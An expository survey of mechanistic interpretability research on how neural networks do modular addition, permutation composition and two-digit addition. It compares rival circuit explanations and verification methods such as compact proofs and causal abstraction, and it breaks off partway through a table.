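The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two sums, which are 2 and 8 modulo 12. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The attention-free network that He and colleagues analysed has the same weakness. The factor behind its false peaks at $2x$ and $2y$ is the square of the Pizza factor.

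### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to compare two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention. In the other, they held the attention pattern constant, so the network could only add the two embeddings before its MLP block.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in $\mathbf{E}_a$ and in $\mathbf{E}_b$. The responses are identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two points, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random choices of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

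*Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a - b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance accounts for most of the variation, as in the Pizza.

They also intervened on the embeddings by keeping only some of the circles:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
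| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, the constant-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on $a - b$. The Pizza formula's success in predicting which inputs would fail after the intervention is better evidence than a close fit alone, because a formula can fit most of the variance and still describe the wrong mechanism. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor.

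Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these extremes. They replaced each attention pattern $M$ with $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a constant pattern and the *attention rate* $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At a fixed width of 128, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as $\alpha$ rose. When the width varied between 32 and 512, this change happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to width making the linear layers more capable but helping attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

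This map includes only networks with clearly circular embeddings, a minority of those trained. They made up 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study, so their results don't establish that Clock and Pizza are the only two algorithms.

### Cosets and approximate cosets

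McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem concerns *cosets*, which here are sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. Modulo 6, division by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and division by 2 gives {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. If the answer to a sum is in both {2, 5} and {1, 3, 5}, it must be 5. The theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the factors have no common divisor greater than 1, so we can add modulo 2 and modulo 3 separately and then intersect the resulting cosets.

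A neuron with a sinusoidal response can pick out a coset. Modulo 6, the cosine of frequency 2 takes the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5, so it is positive only on the coset {0, 3}. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no useful cosets, because its only factors are 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore relax the definition of a coset for prime moduli.

The frequency-2 cosine modulo 7 has the values 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 for 0 to 6. It is positive on 0, 3 and 4, which look unrelated in the usual order. If we count in steps of 4, the numbers come in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the values become 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62. This is a single smooth cycle, in which 3, 0 and 4 are neighbours.

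The step size $d$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the frequency, modulo $n$. Here the frequency is 2 and $d = 4$, because $2 \times 4 = 8$, which is 1 modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues call this reordering of the numbers in steps of $d$ *remapping*. It turns a wave of any frequency into a wave of frequency 1, so neurons with different frequencies can be compared directly. If the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, numbers in the same exact coset first merge into one point. An *approximate coset* is a run of neighbours in the new order, from $c - k_1 d$ to $c + k_2 d$, such as {3, 0, 4}.

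The sum 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7 then works much like the exact theorem. The answers with positive scores are {0, 1, 2} at frequency 1, {4, 1, 5} at frequency 2, and {3, 1, 6} at frequency 3. Only 1 is in all three sets. A network adds the scores instead of intersecting the sets, but 1 still gets the highest total.

At the level of single neurons, the claim is that the input to a first-layer neuron, before its ReLU, has the form

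$$\cos(w_k(a-s_A)) + \cos(w_k(b-s_B))$$

with peaks at $a = s_A$ and $b = s_B$, and that the neuron's output weights peak at $s_A + s_B$. If $a$ is a few steps of size $d$ from $s_A$ and $b$ is a few steps from $s_B$, then $a + b$ is a few steps from $s_A + s_B$. The neuron therefore raises the logits of an approximate coset that contains the right answer. McCracken and colleagues call this a *simple neuron*. It is compatible with the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues measured, because passing a sum of two waves through a ReLU creates such products.

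### How many frequencies a network needs

Because frequencies differ in their near misses, each one added at random gives every wrong answer another chance to score badly, so the probability that a particular wrong answer stays close to the top falls exponentially with the number of frequencies $m$. Since there are $n - 1$ wrong answers to eliminate, $m$ has to grow roughly as the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues derive the condition

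$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

for the correct answer to beat every wrong one by at least $\delta m$ with probability $\rho$. The correct answer's total score is $m$, so $\delta$ is the lead as a fraction of that total. For a lead of about 16% and a probability of one half, the condition simplifies to $m > \ln n$. This gives 4.1 frequencies for modulus 59, 4.7 for modulus 113 and 8.5 for modulus 4,999. Nanda and colleagues' network modulo 113 used five.

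The derivation approximates each cosine by a parabola and assumes that frequencies are random and equally strong. Other choices of $\delta$ and $\rho$ also change the numbers considerably. The derivation therefore predicts logarithmic growth rather than exact numbers. This prediction could easily have been wrong, because a network could have used a fixed number of frequencies or a fixed share of the $n/2$ available.

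McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in MLP networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli up to 4,013, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well for MLPs and for transformers with either constant or trainable attention. They also trained networks with one to four layers over a grid of training settings, with ten random seeds per setting. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy over much of the grid. Sums of single waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough at every layer of the MLPs, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a + b$, the form that the Clock uses.

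One-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding are an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies, as He and colleagues' modulo-23 network did. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

Some of the other evidence comes from easier tests. After remapping, any single wave is positive on a run of neighbouring inputs, so a neuron that responds in a single wave activates on an approximate coset by definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about these cosets. The substantive finding is that neurons respond in single waves, which was already known for smaller sets of networks.

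The results on composite moduli are also hard to count as a test, because McCracken and colleagues take opposite outcomes as support for their theory, which therefore predicted neither. Modulo 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that pick out exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues take as strong evidence that networks tend toward something like the exact theorem. Modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, MLPs trained from 100,000 seeds showed no such tendency, which McCracken and colleagues take as strong evidence that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

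A better test is which frequencies occur together. Among the networks trained on addition modulo 91, those that learned frequency 2 were less likely to learn 1 or 4. This makes sense if networks combine frequencies to eliminate wrong answers, because a frequency and its double give too many of the same wrong answers scores almost as high as the right one.

McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, extend the claim to a task equivalent to adding lists of numbers entry by entry modulo a prime. They describe the learned algorithm as a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem.

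### Discs, circles and tori

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem account could be true even if Clock and Pizza were different implementations of it. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, argue that the two are not distinct in practice. They take all neurons of one frequency together and examine the shape that the neurons' inputs trace out as $a$ and $b$ vary.

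For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases, which are the shifts of the wave in $a$ and the wave in $b$. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the group's activations depend only on $\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b$, and the points for all input pairs form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the activations depend on both points separately, and the shape is a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. The Clock would give a circle, which the theorem rules out for a layer of simple neurons with either kind of phase.

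Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in the group they plotted, and the points formed a disc. The standard network, supposedly a Clock, also had its strongest activations when $a$ was close to $b$. A torus appeared only in an MLP that receives the two embeddings concatenated instead of added.

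To check whether this was typical, they trained 703 networks of each type and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. On a standard measure where 0 means identical, the distributions for constant and trainable attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for the side-by-side MLP. They also counted the holes in the shapes, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus, in networks with up to three layers. Networks with either kind of attention mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

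This is good evidence that the first MLP layers of the two kinds of transformer have similar geometry, and it corrects the view that a standard transformer is a pure Clock. The evidence that the networks compute the same way is weaker, partly because of some of the study's own results. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was about 0.77. Their scores overlap, so the measure can't classify every network, but the groups clearly differ. Distance irrelevance separated them less well, at about 0.21.

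The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with trainable attention combine a simple wave with a Clock-like wave in $a + b$. The phase measurement assumes simple neurons, so it is not suited to detecting this mixture. The mixture might help explain why Zhong and colleagues' standard network stayed equally accurate at all distances when only one circle was left. A network with only the disc should have been less accurate on nearly opposite numbers.

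*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter account of the work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a more moderate version. Both kinds of transformer contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock terms in later layers and in the logits. On this view, the networks have the same components but differ in how much they use each one and where, which fits both the similar geometry and the different gradients.

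### Discovery or loss of detail

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. In an appendix, they refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the solution. They place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the first of these levels. But every accurate network solves modular addition, and the theorem also describes how the network does so, by combining scores from a few frequencies that each narrow down the answer. It is better seen as a coarse description of how the network solves the problem, with Clock and Pizza as finer ones.

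The coarse and fine descriptions make different predictions:

| Question | Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | Clock and Pizza formulas |
|---|---|---|
| How many frequencies will a network use? | About $\log n$ | No prediction |
| Which frequencies will it avoid combining? | Those that share near misses | No prediction |
| Which wrong answers score well at one frequency? | Those a few steps of size $d$ from the right one | The same ones |
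| For which inputs is the right answer's score weakest? | No prediction | Pizza: nearly opposite numbers. Clock: none |
| What happens if attention is held constant? | The abstract algorithm stays the same | The Clock gives way to the Pizza |

The shared description is a discovery where it predicts what the formulas for single circuits don't, most clearly the number of frequencies. It loses detail about particular inputs because the scores in its derivation depend only on $a + b - c$. On the 12-hour clock, it therefore treats 1 + 1 and 10 + 4 as the same case, although a Pizza circuit handles the first perfectly and fails on the second.

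The geometry study has the same problem. It counts the disc and the torus as one family on the grounds that the disc is a projection of the torus, but projections discard information. The pairs (10, 4) and (1, 7) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc, and this difference determines whether a circuit has trouble with opposite numbers.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns that phrases such as "the addition circuit" can hide many different internal parts that play roughly the same role. Grouping these parts is legitimate if the claim specifies which differences it ignores. For transformers and for MLPs with trainable embeddings, there is strong support for the claim that the networks all add modulo $n$ by combining a few frequencies. The claim that they all run the same circuit lacks such support, because removing all but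 one circle makes one network fail at particular distances but leaves another's accuracy independent of distance.

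## Permutation groups: testing rival explanations of the same networks

The networks in the modular-addition dispute differed in their attention, so each rival account could have been right about some of them. On a closely related task, three teams studied the same kind of network and still reached three different explanations. Checking outputs and running ablations didn't settle the disagreement, and one of the teams turned to a stricter test, in which they used an explanation to prove how accurate a network is.

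The task is to combine two permutations. A permutation of three objects rearranges them among positions 1, 2 and 3, and we can write it as a list of destinations. For example, 213 moves the object in position 1 to position 2, moves the one in position 2 to position 1, and leaves the one in position 3 in place. There are six such lists. To get the product $xy$, we apply $y$ first and then $x$. If $x$ is 213 and $y$ is 132, the object in position 1 stays there and then moves to 2, the object in position 2 moves to 3 and stays there, and the object in position 3 moves to 2 and then to 1. The product $xy$ is therefore 231. The product $yx$ is 312, so order matters, unlike in addition.

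Permutations form a *group*, a set in which any two elements have a product and every element can be undone. The numbers modulo $n$ form a group under addition, so modular addition is the same kind of task as composing permutations. Most work on permutations uses five objects, which gives 120 permutations and 14,400 input pairs.

The network has one hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Each neuron receives one number that depends only on $x$ and another that depends only on $y$, and the logit for a candidate answer $z$ is

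$$f(z) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

plus a constant for each $z$. A full explanation has to say what the functions $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$ are and why the sum is largest at $z = xy$.

### Matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. For example, if three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes.

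In their account, the input weights store $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, the neurons compute the product $\rho(x)\rho(y)$, and the output weights score each candidate answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z)^{-1}$. If $z$ is correct, this product is the identity, whose trace is 2. Otherwise it is a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation by 120° or 240°, with trace −1. For modular addition, the matrices are all rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

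For five objects, the main network used two representations. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other is a sign, +1 or −1, for whether a permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps. These two accounted for nearly all of the input weights and about 94% of the output weights. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the 4 × 4 matrices, seven used only the sign, and two were never active. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

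The evidence was weakest for the multiplication. In the 119 neurons, the product $\rho(xy)$ explained only 11.3% of the variance in activation, while $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ separately explained 39.6% and 37.1%. Removing the product part raised the loss from $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the other parts did no harm. So the network depends on the product, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't show how ReLU neurons produce it, except in the one-dimensional case.

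### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and noticed that the input a neuron gets from one permutation takes only a few distinct values. The permutations that give the same value form a coset. For example, we can sort the six permutations of three objects by where they send position 1, which gives the cosets {123, 132}, {213, 231} and {312, 321}. Sorting them by which position they send to 3 also gives cosets. These cosets are exact, unlike the approximate ones proposed for addition modulo a prime.

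Suppose a neuron tests whether the product sends 1 to 3. Let $q$ be the position to which $y$ sends 1, and let $p$ be the position that $x$ sends to 3. The product sends 1 to 3 exactly when $p = q$. Give the positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron receives the value of $p$ from $x$ and minus the value of $q$ from $y$. These inputs cancel only if $p = q$.

In the example above, $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, so the total is −1 − 1 = −2 and the product doesn't send 1 to 3. But the ReLU turns −2 into zero, so this neuron alone can't distinguish that case from a match. A second neuron with both signs reversed would output 2. When either neuron is active, the output weights favour the answers that do *not* send 1 to 3. With enough such neurons to cover every "$i$ goes to $k$", only one answer is left without a penalty.

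Stander and colleagues found that more than 99.2% of neurons in 228 networks concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, and that most were almost exactly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't concentrate left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

They found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign, but they could explain why the logits resemble traces. With three objects, the trace of $\rho(x)\rho(y)\rho(z)^{-1}$ is always one less than the number of positions that $z$ and the correct answer send to the same place. A network that counts matching cosets would therefore rank the answers in the same order, for every input, as one that multiplies matrices and takes traces.

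The third team pointed out gaps in the coset account. It doesn't specify which values the network uses. Many choices would cancel at the right moments, but some of them would make a bad network because the total could also come close to zero when there is no match. The account also does little to constrain the output weights and leaves out the constant added to each logit.

### Sets of vectors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices act on a small set of vectors, and each matrix only moves members of the set onto other members. For three objects the set is the triangle's corners, $\mathbf{b}_1$, $\mathbf{b}_2$ and $\mathbf{b}_3$. For five objects it can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors,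 $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}'$, and up to scaling its weights are

$$l(x) = \mathbf{b}^\top\rho(x)\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad r(y) = -\mathbf{a}^\top\rho(y)\,\mathbf{b}', \qquad u(z) = -\mathbf{b}^\top\rho(z)\,\mathbf{b}'$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is a single vector shared by all the neurons in the circuit. A complete circuit covers every pair, which takes at least nine neurons for the triangle and 25 for the five vectors.

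Because $\rho(x)$ moves corners onto corners, $l(x)$ must equal $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}_1$, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}_2$ or $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}_3$. If these are 1, 0 and −1, we get the coset neuron described above. The formulas also fix the output weights. If the corners have length 1, the neuron for "1 goes to 3" has output weight −1 for answers that send 1 to 3 and 0.5 for all others.

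With nine such neurons and no sign-reversed partners, we can work out the score of every candidate for the product of 213 and 132:

| Candidate | Trace | Positions that match the right answer | Score from nine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **231** | **2** | **3** | **2** |
| 213 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 132 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 321 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 123 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The trace explains 80% of the variance in the last column, although the nine neurons never compute a trace. A good fit between logits and traces is therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

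The circuit is also symmetric. Changing $x$ or $y$ only changes which neuron plays which role, so all 36 input pairs produce the same six scores, and the correct answer always scores 1.5 higher than the best wrong one.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights fit their description if and only if they fit both earlier ones, meaning that they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons fit together. The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first study. Permutations of five objects have two representations by 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learned one far more often than the other. The more frequently learned one can work with a set of five vectors, and so with 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons, out of the 128 available.

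### Why interventions did not settle it

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with interventions, and all of the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 have no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The accuracies after each intervention were nevertheless similar:

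| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last row matters most because Stander and colleagues had presented it as a result the matrix account could not predict. The loss fell in both kinds of network. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the account gained little support from passing them, because networks that use a different algorithm pass them too.

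### Compact proofs

A proof in this setting is a computation that guarantees a minimum accuracy over the whole input domain. Two such proofs require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while declaring that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a good explanation should allow a short computation to give a strong guarantee.

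They tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. Running all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. By splitting the network into its separate paths, they could restrict the check to sequences with at most three different numbers. That proof took about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that took about a sixteenth as many operations as that one guaranteed only 70%.

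The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. An ablation would replace an unexplained part with a neutral value, but a proof must hold even for the most damaging value. If several parts of the network each have a small unexplained remainder, the proof must also cover the case where they all push towards the same wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models.

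For permutations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes the real weights and a proposed explanation and works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the three formulas exactly.
2. It finds the margin $M$ by which the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, a single run gives the margin for every input pair.
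3. For each pair, it computes an upper limit $D(x,y)$ on how far the differences between the two networks' logits could reduce that margin. This limit comes from the sizes of the differences in the weights, so there is no need to compute all 120 logits.
4. It counts the pairs for which $M > D(x,y)$. The real network must get these right, because its own margin is at least $M - D(x,y)$.

In the three-object example, $M$ is 1.5. If every logit of the real network is within 0.7 of its idealised value, the margin shrinks by at most 1.4, so the network must be right on all 36 pairs. If the logits can be off by 0.8, the margin could shrink by 1.6, and the proof guarantees nothing, even if the network gets every pair right.

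A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures how far the real weights are from the idealised ones instead of assuming that the explanation is correct. A good result requires the two sets of weights to be close, so a lookup table with the same outputs would not achieve one. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, describes the method as a measure of both accuracy and simplicity, and interventions provide no comparable measure of simplicity.

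### Results for five objects

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while their program took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the vectors for each network. The saving grows with the size of the group, because the computation needed for brute force rises with the cube of the number of permutations, while that needed for the proof rises with the square.

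The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for all of them, because it had to assume the worst case for everything that account leaves unspecified. The paper doesn't describe a program for the matrix account, which has no formula for the multiplication step. The comparison is good evidence for the third account on the networks where its program succeeded, but the 0% result is weaker evidence against the coset account. The paper notes that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

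The guarantees were either close to 100% or close to zero. In 45 of the other 55 networks, inspection showed that the explanation was wrong. Some had a vector $\mathbf{a}$ that varied between neurons, and these tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs of vectors, so the symmetry argument fails for them, and nobody has a complete account of how they get their answers. The remaining ten or so networks appeared to fit the explanation but didn't get the 95% guarantee.

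All 100 networks use single representations and are constant on cosets, and nearly all of their answers are correct. By the standards of the two earlier studies, all of them would have counted as explained. Wu and colleagues found the networks they didn't understand because the proofs failed. An explanation drawn from one trained network would have been wrong for almost half of the others, despite the same architecture, task and training data. The proportion that failed inspection was similar for four objects (48%) and higher for the even permutations of five objects (78%).

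### Extending proofs to language models

These proofs depend on a person working out the algorithm and designing a proof around it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a 2026 paper on compact proofs, proposes a general recipe based on *crosscoders*, auxiliary networks that reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The recipe passes an error limit from layer to layer:

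$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible gap between the real activations at layer $l$ and the reconstruction, $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $t_l$ is the new error made in predicting one layer's features from those of the layer before.

Much of $t_l$ arises because several features act on the same neuron, and a ReLU's response to a sum isn't the sum of its responses to the individual inputs. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input. An extra training penalty raised this share to 80%, but reconstruction error rose by 20%. The resulting limits are useful for a single MLP block but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

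Another approach is to prove a weaker claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input of a pretrained transformer and certifies that it persists for all sufficiently small changes to that input. Some published findings that look alike on single inputs give different results under this test. The certificate covers more than a single-input trace, but it still covers only a neighbourhood of one input, which is far smaller than a domain such as all pairs of permutations.

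### Many explanations of one tiny network

The three accounts of permutation networks are largely compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and is small enough to search exhaustively.

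They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value could be read from the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. An *interchange intervention* tests whether some neurons hold an intermediate step. It is activation patching with the prediction that the output will change as it would if the same step were replaced in the algorithm. Testing just two algorithms, they found 159 mappings from steps to neurons that passed every such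 test, including mappings for both algorithms.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, but did not bring it down to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

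The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm found in two slightly different places counts as two explanations. But the XOR network perfectly passed the tests for two different algorithms on every possible input, so covering the whole input domain is not enough to single out one algorithm. It helps to have more inputs and more intermediate values that could go wrong, and a function with only four possible inputs offers very few.

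### Causal abstraction and its limits

Interchange interventions are part of a theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a part of the network's state and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions for which the algorithm predicts the network's output.

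Researchers often apply a function, called an alignment map, to the activations and look for the variable in the result rather than in a set of neurons. Most of them use only linear maps, such as rotations, and train the map to maximize the score. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given a few further conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that every layer's activations can be set to produce any output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

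Roughly, this happens because activations that distinguish every input contain enough information to compute any variable of any algorithm. A sufficiently complicated map can do that computation itself and then choose activations that produce the required output. The high score then reflects the map's computation and is weak evidence about the network's.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a non-linear map, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. On a simpler task that compares pairs of vectors, maps for an untrained network reached more than 80% accuracy. One algorithm for that task stayed near 50% with every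 map tested, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still not being powerful enough.

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, their construction is an extreme form of overfitting, and nothing guarantees that a researcher could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but it doesn't explain away the experimental results, because the experiments scored the learned maps on interventions held out from training.

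Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the trivial result. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. A researcher who allows nonlinear maps for this reason has no principled limit on how complex the maps can be.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. An explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it may be good enough, even if a rival does equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Accepting rival explanations is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but a claim that a network uses one algorithm rather than another needs more than predictive success. For such claims, they suggest stricter criteria, including that an explanation account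 for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. They acknowledge that large language models might have this problem to a lesser degree, but argue that anyone who believes so should show why.

A control with random weights offers some practical protection against maps flexible enough to fit an untrained model. In the sentence task, an eight-layer non-linear map fitted a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. The score for a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

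## Two-digit addition in language models: from one graph to 10,000 prompts

A language model accepts far too many inputs to list, but there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers can therefore check a claim about these sums on every input, as they could with the small networks. In 2024 and 2025, three teams studied how language models do simple addition. One described it as a graph of features, another as a collection of rules of thumb, and the third as a form of trigonometry. Later experiments suggest that these descriptions overlap more than they first seemed to.

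### One graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and built an attribution graph for its answer, 95. At the "=" token, where the model produces the answer, the graph splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, leading from features for numbers around 30 and around 59 to features for sums around 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that is active when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feeds features for sums ending in 5. The two paths then join to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

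To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features in the model, setting each activation to the negative of its original value. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right first digit but the wrong last digit. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. If the model had replaced the 6 with a second 9, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same kind of replacement in the second test would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Reversing the features for the rough size of the operands disturbed the size path and left the last digit unchanged.

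These interventions are good evidence that the model computes size and last digit separately on this prompt, but they don't establish that it does the same for 17 + 48.

### Plotting a feature over every pair

Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it. For sums, Ameisen and colleagues used a better method, borrowed from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which plotted the activity of single neurons. An *operand plot* is a 100 by 100 grid in which the cell for each pair $(a, b)$ shows how active a feature is at the "=" token of $a + b$.

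| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| Stripe along one row or column | One operand, such as $a = 36$ |
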